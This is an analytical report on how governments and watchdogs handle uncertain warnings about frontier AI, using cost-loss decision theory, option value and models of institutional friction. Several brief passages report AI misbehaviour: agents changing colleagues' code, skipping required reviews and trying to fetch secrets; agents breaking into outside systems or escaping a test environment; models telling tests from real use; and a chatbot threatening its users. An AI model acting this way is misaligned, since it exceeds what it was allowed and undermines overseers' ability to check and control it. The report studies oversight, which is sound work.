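# Whether institutions respond well to AI problems that are known but do not yet force action

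## How a warning becomes action, and where it can stop

A below-threshold problem is one that a watchdog has identified but that is not yet evident enough to force an institution to act. A watchdog is a person or body whose job is to find and report problems, such as an auditor, inspector, evaluator, ombudsman or safety researcher. Such problems arise in medicine, banking, engineering and war, and are now common in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testers find that a model behaves worryingly, or that a safety method has a gap, and they tell a company or a minister. Often nobody has been harmed yet, and the evidence leaves room for doubt.

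In a typical case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

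### Terms

A warning is a report that harm is likely, and it has to reach someone who can act before the harm occurs or grows. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016), a study of how outsiders alert Western governments to coming violence, argues for distinguishing warnings from signs and indications. The distinction is useful for AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That count is a sign, and it becomes a warning when somebody tells a minister what harm it points to. The AISI letter meets the definition, but only weakly, because the institute wrote that capabilities "could" outrun control, not that they probably would.

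An institution's response threshold is the level of evidence or alarm at which it acts. The trigger is the event or finding that sets off a response, and it need not be the most harmful event or the best evidence of the danger. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists used to press for new rules, describes the harm from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island as "too small to measure". Yet for decades afterwards no company began building a new nuclear plant in the United States. Regulation was already tightening before 1979, so the accident may have strengthened a trend more than started one. The catalogue also includes the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The pandemic killed millions, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on virus research.

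Response lag is the time between a warning and the moment a response takes effect, which can come after a law passes. The US passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled ten million gallons of oil, but the act phased in double hulls for tankers, so part of the protection came later. Lags can also shrink. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government takes to fix known software weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

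A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A warning shot is a limited incident that shows a larger danger is real while there is still time to prevent it. AI Impacts cites a stricter usage in which only a global catastrophe qualifies. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. A miss is a real danger that an institution did not act on in time.

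### From noticing to acting

Before a warning can lead to action, someone has to notice the problem and report it. The recipient has to believe the report and rank the problem against other demands on money and attention. Then someone with the authority to decide has to do so, and people have to carry out the decision. Some institutions have designed a shorter version of this process. The European Union's system for warning of violent conflict, for example, runs from analysis to political prioritisation to planning preventive work, according to EUISS (2024), the EU's own security think tank. Much of the writing on where warnings stop comes from conflict prevention and intelligence, so it is a better guide to the kinds of obstacle than to how often each one occurs in AI.

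Noticing a problem depends on access. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days. In an ordinary business, problems may go unnoticed simply because nobody is looking. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece, Miller writes that when his company began monitoring its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), it found them changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews 50 to 100 steps into a task. This is one firm's anecdote, but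 Miller's doubt that anyone would otherwise have noticed seems reasonable.

A person who notices a problem may have no duty to report it. One of Miller's agents tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. Miller reads the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs debated in late November 2026, as leaving firms free to choose whether to report such a near miss. Narayan had said in October that amendments to the bill would cover the reporting of near misses, so either the text does not do what Narayan said it would or Miller reads it too narrowly. Other warnings reach few people because AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. There can be good reason for that, since publishing a method of attack helps attackers, but it leaves few outsiders able to press for a response.

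Getting a warning believed is harder, because decision makers tend to want more certainty than a watchdog can offer. Governments and donors typically ask for more data before they act on a warning of conflict, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*. Nobody can yet meet that demand for a below-threshold problem. Officials also have to consider the consequences of a false alarm. The standing of the source matters too, because others can hold officials to account for rejecting a warning from a trustworthy and authoritative source, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, an account of Meyer's research.

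Writers on the subject disagree about why warnings usually fail to produce action. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an article in the national-security publication The Cipher Brief, argues that the analysis is rarely the problem. It cites Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, COVID-19 and the Afghan collapse of 2021 as cases in which sound warnings never became decisions. Meyer and Otto take nearly the opposite view. They think the literature puts too much emphasis on political will and treats the warning itself as unproblematic. Watchdogs can improve matters by writing and delivering better warnings if the warnings are at fault, but this will change little if the recipients are. The Cipher Brief's cases only weakly support its argument, because all of them are disasters that happened, and anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the correct warning from the wrong ones.

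A recipient who believes a warning still has to weigh it against other work. Union of International Associations' *Failure to respond to emerging threats* gives one explanation for official passivity, which is that early in a crisis the stakes look low and nobody knows whether it will escalate. Existing emergencies also take attention away from risks that are still abstract. An organisation's structure can make this worse. *Reinvigorating Early Warning for Conflict Prevention in the Post-Lisbon European Union* (2013) includes a prediction that the EU's new arrangements could slow responses through a growing volume of noise, too much hierarchy and a tighter bottleneck at the top. Burnham gave an example from his own office when he told MPs that others had to persuade him to put an AI minister in the cabinet at all. He had taken office only in July, and by November he was calling the development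 of AI a tipping point.

The person with the authority to act on a warning may have reasons not to. Asked on 6 December 2026 about forcing developers by law to allow independent testing, the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said such a law would risk losing access to models from abroad, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. His concern is reasonable, because the companies at the frontier are mostly American or Chinese, and testers need access to the models whatever their legal powers. But the 17 days in September showed that Britain can lose access without passing any law, so relying on goodwill does not remove the risk either.

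Even a decision to act can achieve little. EUISS identifies the weak spot of the EU's warning system as the lack of any mechanism to sustain preventive action. After the AISI letter, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek international agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. A committee and a summit are ways to decide on a response, so the response lag continues until something they decide takes effect.

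### Four tests of an intelligent response

Early warning is desirable only insofar as it gives decision makers the chance to respond appropriately and in time, according to another entry in the online encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations. To judge real cases, this report counts a response as appropriate if it comes in time, is in proportion to the danger, addresses the cause and can be revised.

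A response comes in time if it takes effect before the harm becomes serious or hard to reverse. The response lag therefore has to be judged against the time that remains. A one-year lag is short for a danger that builds over decades but long for one that doubles in months. A warning has to leave enough time to act, but people can treat that time as a reason to delay, and Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* gives climate change as the example.

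A response is proportionate when its cost and reach fit the likelihood and size of the harm, as far as people could know them when they decided. Early in December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that AI could undermine the encryption behind online banking and government secrets, but said it did not yet see an immediate and widespread threat. Advising organisations with high-value data to move to stronger encryption, without issuing an emergency order to everybody, is proportionate to that danger.

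When the public is alarmed, it is easy to overlook whether a response addresses the cause. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal. AI Impacts lists the disease among the events that contributed to European opposition to genetically modified crops, though it rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low. That opposition led to national bans and a de facto EU moratorium, which, whatever their merits, did not address cattle feed.

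A response is open to revision if the institution can tighten, loosen or drop it as evidence comes in. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors and later restarted some of them. Germany decided to close its reactors permanently, which is much harder to reverse. The ability to revise matters most for problems that do not yet force action, because the first decision rests on limited evidence and will sometimes be wrong.

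Deciding not to act can pass all four tests. An institution has responded intelligently if it examines a warning in time, judges the danger small or the remedy worse than the harm, gives its reasons and settles what would reopen the question, even though nothing visible follows. Reynolds's refusal to legislate at least rests on a reason others can check, because the case for refusing would weaken if access to foreign models became secure or disappeared anyway. "Monitoring" is more ambiguous. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said it was "monitoring developments closely" after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, according to ITPro's *Reports*. (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the OpenAI case as an escape from a test environment, which the company disclosed in July.) Monitoring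 passes if the regulator knows what it is watching for and what it would then do; otherwise it puts off the decision.

The outcome alone does not show whether a response was intelligent, because an official may ignore a sound warning and be lucky, or weigh the evidence carefully and still misjudge the risk. *Reinvigorating Early Warning for Conflict Prevention in the Post-Lisbon European Union* concedes that nobody can expect to get warning and response right every time. That is a reason to judge an institution on how it handles many warnings rather than one.

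### Who watches frontier AI

The UK founded AISI in November 2023. Narayan told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), and AISI says it tests leading systems before release and informs policymakers. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that AISI's testing was disconnected from regulatory action. It called for a regulator with powers to compel access, set conditions for public release and intervene when testers identify harms (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). AISI's current access is also uneven. It wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had its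 Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). By mid-October AISI was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The centre is now called CAISSI, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the centre had by then completed more than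 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that companies were free to decide what to change in response to its findings. Its remit is to work through voluntary agreements and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That wording favours dangers that testers can already demonstrate, and they often cannot yet do so convincingly for problems below the response threshold.

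Independent evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR and Britain's Apollo Research, test models largely by arrangement with the companies that build them. They can publish what they find, within the terms of access, and refuse to endorse a company's claims, but they cannot order a company to change anything.

Staff inside the companies often see a problem first, and their employer decides what to do about it. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord promising internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and independent board committees. The committees would receive the audit reports and see that managers fix any shortcomings. Such a committee could compel action within its own company, which no other watchdog of frontier AI described so far can do. But the accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump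 Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), so the committee has this power only as long as the company keeps its promise.

Other watchdogs gather evidence without testing models themselves. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harms and near misses, mostly after someone else has made them public. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI assess research for governments, but neither can bind a state or a company. In 2026, the UN panel concluded that policymakers were struggling to keep up with the pace of AI development (Moon, July 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

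The government testers, outside evaluators, database maintainers and scientific panels have no power to make a developer change or withhold a model. Legislators, ministers, courts, company boards and regulators hold that power, though some regulators hold it only in a related area, such as personal data for the Information Commissioner's Office.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people in power use what watchdogs tell them. Decision theory offers a standard for when to act on an uncertain warning. Political scientists have tried to explain why institutions wait, and psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to ambiguous dangers. Histories cover warnings that officials ignored, some that they heeded and some that were wrong. Auditors and ombudsmen count what happens to their recommendations, and there is a record of how AI warnings were handled in 2025 and 2026.

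## When it is right to act on an uncertain warning

Decision theory has a simple standard for when an institution should act on a warning that may be wrong. Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. If the probability of harm is p, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L. The institution should therefore act when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

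Weather forecasters have used this cost-loss rule for decades. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model behind it to 1922, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, uses it to calculate what a forecast is worth to people who face different costs. The American judge Learned Hand proposed much the same test for negligence, under which someone is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm.

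Under the rule, the threshold for acting need not be 50%. Richardson lists thresholds from studies of real decisions: 3% for drying raisins, 2 to 5% for orchard owners, 1 to 12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. They are low because the precautions cost much less than the losses they prevent. A council that grits whenever the chance of ice passes 12.5% will often treat a road that never freezes, but over many winters it will lose less than a council that waits until ice is likely.

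### What one warning is worth

Suppose that acting on a problem does 1 unit of harm, such as a month's delay to a product, and that ignoring a real danger does 50, such as the damage from a serious fault in the product. The institution should then act only if the chance of real danger is above 1/50, or 2%. If only 1% of problems of this kind are real dangers, and the institution knows nothing else about this one, it should not act.

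Now a watchdog examines each problem. It issues warnings for 80% of the real dangers and 10% of the safe cases. Out of 10,000 problems, 100 are real dangers and 9,900 are safe, so the watchdog issues 80 correct warnings and 990 false ones. The probability that any one warning is correct is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%. That is well above 2%, so the institution should act on a single warning, even though about 12 of every 13 warnings are false. If the watchdog issues no warning, the probability that the problem is a real danger falls to about 0.2%, and the institution should do nothing.

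The table compares several policies over the same 10,000 problems. It follows the formula that CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, uses to score forecasts. Every action costs C, whether or not it was needed, and every miss costs L. The last two policies assume three watchdogs of the same quality who work independently and charge nothing.

| Policy | Real dangers missed | Safe cases acted on | Total cost |
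|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Always act | 0 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Act on one watchdog's warning | 20 | 990 | 2,070 |
| Act only if all three watchdogs warn | 49 | 10 | about 2,500 |
| Act if at least two of the three warn | 10 | 277 | about 890 |

A single watchdog of fixed skill can miss fewer dangers only by raising more false alarms, so more warnings are not always better. If it lowered its threshold for warning and caught 95% of real dangers but also flagged about 30% of safe cases, the total cost of acting on its warnings would rise to about 3,300. The 10% false-alarm rate used here is an assumption, and we can learn the real rate only from the record of actual warnings.

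How many false alarms an institution should accept depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed problem. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) illustrates this with an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because a missed heart attack can be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

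A company that pays to act on a warning may also bear only part of the losses from ignoring it. Many AI harms fall on people outside the company that built the system, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose the company in the example pays the full cost of acting but would bear only 5 of the 50 in losses. Its own threshold is then 1/5, or 20%, so it loses money on average by acting on a warning that is 7.5% likely to be right. The warning is still above the threshold for society, so a company can reason correctly about its own interests and fail to act when it should.

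### Waiting for a second and third warning

Many institutions want a warning to be more likely right than wrong before they act. If the odds of a real danger start at 1 to 99, this takes three independent warnings. A real danger is eight times as likely as a safe case to produce a warning (80% against 10%), so each independent warning multiplies the odds by eight. The odds rise to 8 to 99 (about 7.5%) after one warning, 64 to 99 (39%) after two, and 512 to 99 (84%) after three.

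Requiring all three watchdogs to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses 49 of the 100 real dangers, compared with 20 for an institution that acts on one warning. Its total loss is also higher, even on the generous assumption that the extra watchdogs work for free and report at once. More watchdogs are still well worth having if the institution does not require them all to agree. Acting when any two of the three agree has by far the lowest total loss in the table.

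This arithmetic assumes that the warnings are independent. If three watchdogs rely on the same test result, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability stays at 7.5%. Partial overlap also has a large effect. If half the time the second watchdog simply copies the first, two warnings raise the probability to only about 12%, not 39%. An institution that treats every warning as independent will become too confident, while one that correctly discounts the copies may never reach 50%. The overlap matters less for an institution that follows the cost-loss rule, because the first warning was already enough to justify acting.

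Overlap is a realistic worry for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to, so two evaluators who use the same benchmark can make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could lower every evaluator's detection rate at once. If the watchdog in the example caught only 30% of real dangers, the probability of danger after a warning would be 2.9%, which is still high enough to justify acting. But silence would be less reassuring, because the probability after it would be 0.8% instead of 0.2%.

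### What a delay costs

The analysis so far has assumed that the danger stays the same size while the institution decides. A problem that doubles every four months doubles six times in 24 months, so an institution that takes 24 months to respond faces a problem 64 times as large as the one in the warning. If it responds in 12 months, the problem is eight times as large.

The four-month figure is only an illustration, but the best AI systems do improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years, as Bengio and colleagues point out. By their account, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew during 2025 from under 10 minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. At that rate, task length would at least triple in a year and grow at least ninefold over a 24-month lag. Task length measures capability, not danger, and harm may grow faster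 or slower.

Growth lowers the threshold for acting early. If the loss grew in step with the problem, from 50 to 3,200, and early action would prevent all of it at a cost of 1, a probability of about 0.03% would be enough. Acting late raises the threshold, because L covers only the loss that a response can still prevent. If a law takes effect when it can prevent only 5 of the 50, the threshold rises to 20%. An institution that responds slowly therefore has to start earlier, on weaker evidence, than one that responds quickly. If British government departments do now fix known software weaknesses in eight days, they can wait for firmer evidence than Parliament can.

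### When waiting is worth it

Waiting makes sense if it is likely to bring information that would change the decision. In the example, acting straight after one warning costs 1. Suppose the institution can first ask a second, independent watchdog, free and with no delay, and acts only if the second watchdog agrees with the first. If the second finds nothing, the probability drops to about 1.8%, just under the threshold, so the institution need not act. This approach costs 0.9 on average, a tenth less than acting straight away.

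A short delay can easily cancel that saving. If a real danger has more than about a 3.4% chance of doing its damage while the institution waits for the second opinion, acting at once has the lower expected loss. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting has no benefit to offset the delay if no new information is coming.

A stronger reason to wait is that a wrong rule may stay in force for years. If the measure is so hard to drop that the burden of acting is 10 rather than 1, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%, and it takes two independent warnings to justify acting instead of one. Rules about AI can go out of date quickly. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model runs. A legislature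 that can easily amend such a rule can justify passing it on weaker evidence.

The case for waiting changes when the harm is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop natural land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. The owner can leave the land alone and still build on it in ten years, but cannot restore it after building. They showed that a decision maker who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation and be too inclined to build now. They called the value overlooked in such a decision quasi-option value.

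When building is the irreversible step, keeping options open means not building. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers cases where doing nothing is the irreversible step. Its example is a polluted lake to which trout may never return, even after the pollution stops, because a less desirable fish has taken their place. A government that controls the pollution can let it resume if it later finds that the lake was never at risk, but a government that waits cannot bring the trout back if it finds that the lake was at risk.

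They measure the effect by comparing how much later information is worth under each choice:

(value of later information if the government acts now) − (value of later information if it does not)

If this difference is positive, the prospect of learning more, which is usually given as a reason to delay, strengthens the case for acting now. It is positive when inaction would remove the choices that the information could guide. For example, learning how valuable the trout were is useless once they are gone.

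Two of the model's assumptions do not apply easily to AI. Fisher and Hanemann assume that a government can lift its controls later, but a company may never recover a lead it loses during a pause. They also assume that information arrives regardless of what the government does, but much of what governments know about frontier AI depends on what they require companies to disclose.

The option-value argument also depends on a narrow meaning of "irreversible", in which later action cannot make good a loss without too great a sacrifice. In a broader sense, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, any loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is a good example of the narrow sense because the developer cannot recall them. A temporary hold on publication while testers investigate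 a warning is much easier to undo, so the argument supports the hold even if the warning is weak.

### How much evidence AI policy needs

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. These are the harms that false alarms and misses can cause. Their review makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma alone does not settle how likely a danger has to be before a government should act. That depends on the burden a particular measure would impose and the harm it would prevent.

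In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models would do so, but the possible loss was huge and the safeguards were presumably a small burden by comparison. Under the cost-loss rule, even a low probability of harm justified them.

Waiting has brought some information. When the review came out in February 2026, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that empirical evidence was starting to appear (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). But a government that had waited for the previous year would have added a year to its response lag.

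Others want stronger evidence before governments act. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future risks from advanced models, and wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues against the attitude behind them.

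The position of Bommasani and his co-authors partly follows from the rule, because a highly committal policy is expensive or hard to undo, which makes C large and raises the threshold. But the size of the loss matters just as much. A measure that costs 10 needs a probability of 20% if it would prevent a loss of 50, and only 0.2% if it would prevent a loss of 5,000, so no single standard of evidence can suit both cases. Casado is right that L should include only the harm that AI adds, but waiting until that harm is well understood pushes the threshold towards certainty whatever the stakes.

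Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Researchers pay less attention to harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory, and the companies that regulation would affect fund much of the research. Companies also don't always report their failures. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat, a chatbot it released in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. In terms of the worked example, the detection rate is lower than it looks, so a lack of evidence should reassure governments less than it does.

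They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. This comparison is weaker than the rest of their argument because they chose cases where the danger was real, which cannot show how often a demand for more proof was justified.

In their main proposal, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers carry out their work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers produce the missing evidence. They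 list fifteen such measures, and by their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have since begun to add others, such as incident reporting.

The cost-loss rule supports this proposal, because process rules have a low C and can improve later decisions. Casper and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the downside of registration practically negligible. Paperwork takes time, and the information is useful only if it could change what someone does. An incident report has no benefit if no official reads it or if none has the power to act on it.

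In practice the two sides are closer than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article is vague about what regulators should do. The group that wrote the article has since asked governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and give legal protection to outside researchers who act in good faith. The two sides now disagree mostly about how strong the evidence should be for expensive restrictions.

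In reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, Price argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He concluded that those who dismiss such a risk carry the heavier burden of proof. The relationship between disaster and probability follows from C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If the cost stays at 1 and the loss rises from 50 to 5,000, the probability that justifies acting falls from 2% to 0.02%.

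But Price sets a low bar only for taking a risk seriously, which costs little. A measure that costs a thousand times as much as an investigation needs a higher probability to justify it. The rule also runs into difficulty if L is the death of everyone, because almost any probability above zero then seems to justify almost any measure, and the rule can no longer separate a sound warning from a far-fetched one. Part of the remedy is to count every downside of an action, including medical advances it might delay and new dangers it might create.

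### When nobody knows the probability

The most serious objection to applying the rule to AI is that nobody knows p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. With weather forecasts like Richardson's, forecasters can compare thousands of past predictions with what happened and correct them, but there is no such record for a first catastrophe.

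The objection is right about precise figures, but applying the rule only requires judging whether the probability is above or below the threshold. In the worked example, one warning justifies acting if the starting probability was above about 0.25%, so the assumed 1% could be nearly four times too high without changing the decision. The decision would also be the same if the watchdog raised false alarms in almost 40% of safe cases instead of 10%. An institution that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide, and if it declines to spend 1 to prevent a loss of 50, it is acting as if the probability were below 2%.

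Sometimes the uncertainty is too wide for this to help. According to Price, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. On the engineers' figure, a precaution was worth taking if it cost less than a hundredth of the loss. On the managers' figure, it had to cost less than a hundred-thousandth. Casper and colleagues count nine successful Challenger launches before the disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100, there was a 91% chance of nine successes, so they were only very weak evidence for the managers' figure. For the same reason, the lack of a catastrophe from AI so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, particularly as the systems keep changing.

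One alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case, which decision theorists call the maximin rule. In the example, the worst result of acting is a loss of 1 and the worst result of not acting is a loss of 50, so maximin means acting whether or not there is a warning. Over 10,000 problems the losses total 10,000, nearly five times the total from acting only on one watchdog's warnings. Maximin also gives no clear answer if the response could itself lead to disaster.

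Another limit of the cost-loss rule is that it minimises average cost over many decisions. A government facing a single danger it could not recover from has no later decisions to average over, so it may reasonably pay more than p × L to avoid that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the uncertainty that policymakers should instead stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates. But cheap measures that a government can easily drop, such as incident reporting, commit it to very little. Their C is so small that the probability of harm can exceed C/L even when it is low and poorly known.

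## Theories of why institutions wait and then act suddenly

The cost-loss rule describes when an institution should act, but political scientists who study when institutions do act often find that policy barely moves for years and then changes a great deal at once. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) calls this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology. It explains the pattern by how few problems officials can attend to at a time and how much effort it takes to reach a decision.

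### How pressure builds behind a threshold

Governments usually lack attention rather than information, because agencies, campaigners, researchers and auditors send officials more reports than they can read. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where American guards abused prisoners. Policymakers already had plenty of information pointing to problems there, but they treated it as irrelevant until the news media published photographs.

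Institutions may not act even on problems that have their attention. An American law needs majorities in both houses of Congress and, usually, the president's agreement, and opponents can block it at each stage. Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas. Jones and Baumgartner use the term "friction" for the combined slowing effect of limited attention and the difficulty of reaching decisions.

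They model friction with a threshold. A signal is any detectable change in the world that might call for action, such as a watchdog's finding. Signals that an institution does not respond to add up as pressure. In the simplest version of the model, with a threshold T:

- pressure = pressure left over from earlier years + this year's signal
- response = 0 if the pressure is T or less
- response = the whole of the pressure if it is more than T, after which the pressure returns to zero

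The table applies this rule to a problem whose signals grow by one unit a year, with T set at 12. The last column is for an imaginary institution without friction, which responds to each signal in full as it arrives.

| Year | New signal | Pressure | Response with friction | Response without friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
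| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The problem grows smoothly, but the institution does nothing for four years and then, in year 5, makes a change three times the size of that year's signal. The year 5 signal triggers the change by adding to the signals that had already accumulated, and two thirds of the change is a response to those earlier signals. Someone who looked only at year 5 would think that the institution had overreacted.

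Pressure can also fall. If the signal in year 4 is a reassuring −4, the institution acts in year 6 instead of year 5. A partial response delays the large one even more. If the institution relieves 40% of the pressure each year while pressure is below the threshold, the large response does not come until year 7. A voluntary code or a new committee may relieve pressure in this way, whether or not it makes anyone safer, because pressure in the model measures demand for action, not danger.

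The cost-loss rule also sets a threshold for action, so having one is not in itself a failing. But that threshold depends only on the costs and losses at stake, while the thresholds that Jones and Baumgartner describe also depend on factors unrelated to the danger. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet month can be ignored in a month crowded with other issues, and a governing party may be more sensitive to an issue because of who its voters are. Governments can also overreact to weak signals. Jones and Baumgartner's example is the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

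### The test on budgets

Jones and Baumgartner tested their model against an older theory, incrementalism, in which officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly. If each adjustment is the sum of many separate influences, yearly changes should follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones.

Jones and Baumgartner pooled the inflation-adjusted yearly percentage changes in each category of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, there were far more tiny changes and more huge ones, but fewer of moderate size. Other researchers found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

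Jones and Baumgartner tested whether friction could produce this shape by running a million random signals through a simulated institution that responded to only 40% of the pressure below a high threshold. The signals had a kurtosis of 3.0, and the responses had a kurtosis of 371. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises as more of the variation comes from extreme values. The real budgets still had a sharper peak and more extreme changes than the simulation, so friction of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Jones and Baumgartner suggest that the model lacks momentum, as when people join a campaign because it seems to be winning.

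Jones, Zalányi and colleagues fit budget data better with a later version of the model in *Dynamic Threshold Modeling of Budget Changes* (2009). They found that a single threshold produced too few extreme changes, while three thresholds more closely matched American budgets and French budgets going back to 1820. But they had to choose six numbers to fit the model to each country's data. A model with that many adjustable numbers will usually fit better than a simple one, so the improvement is only weak evidence that governments have three thresholds.

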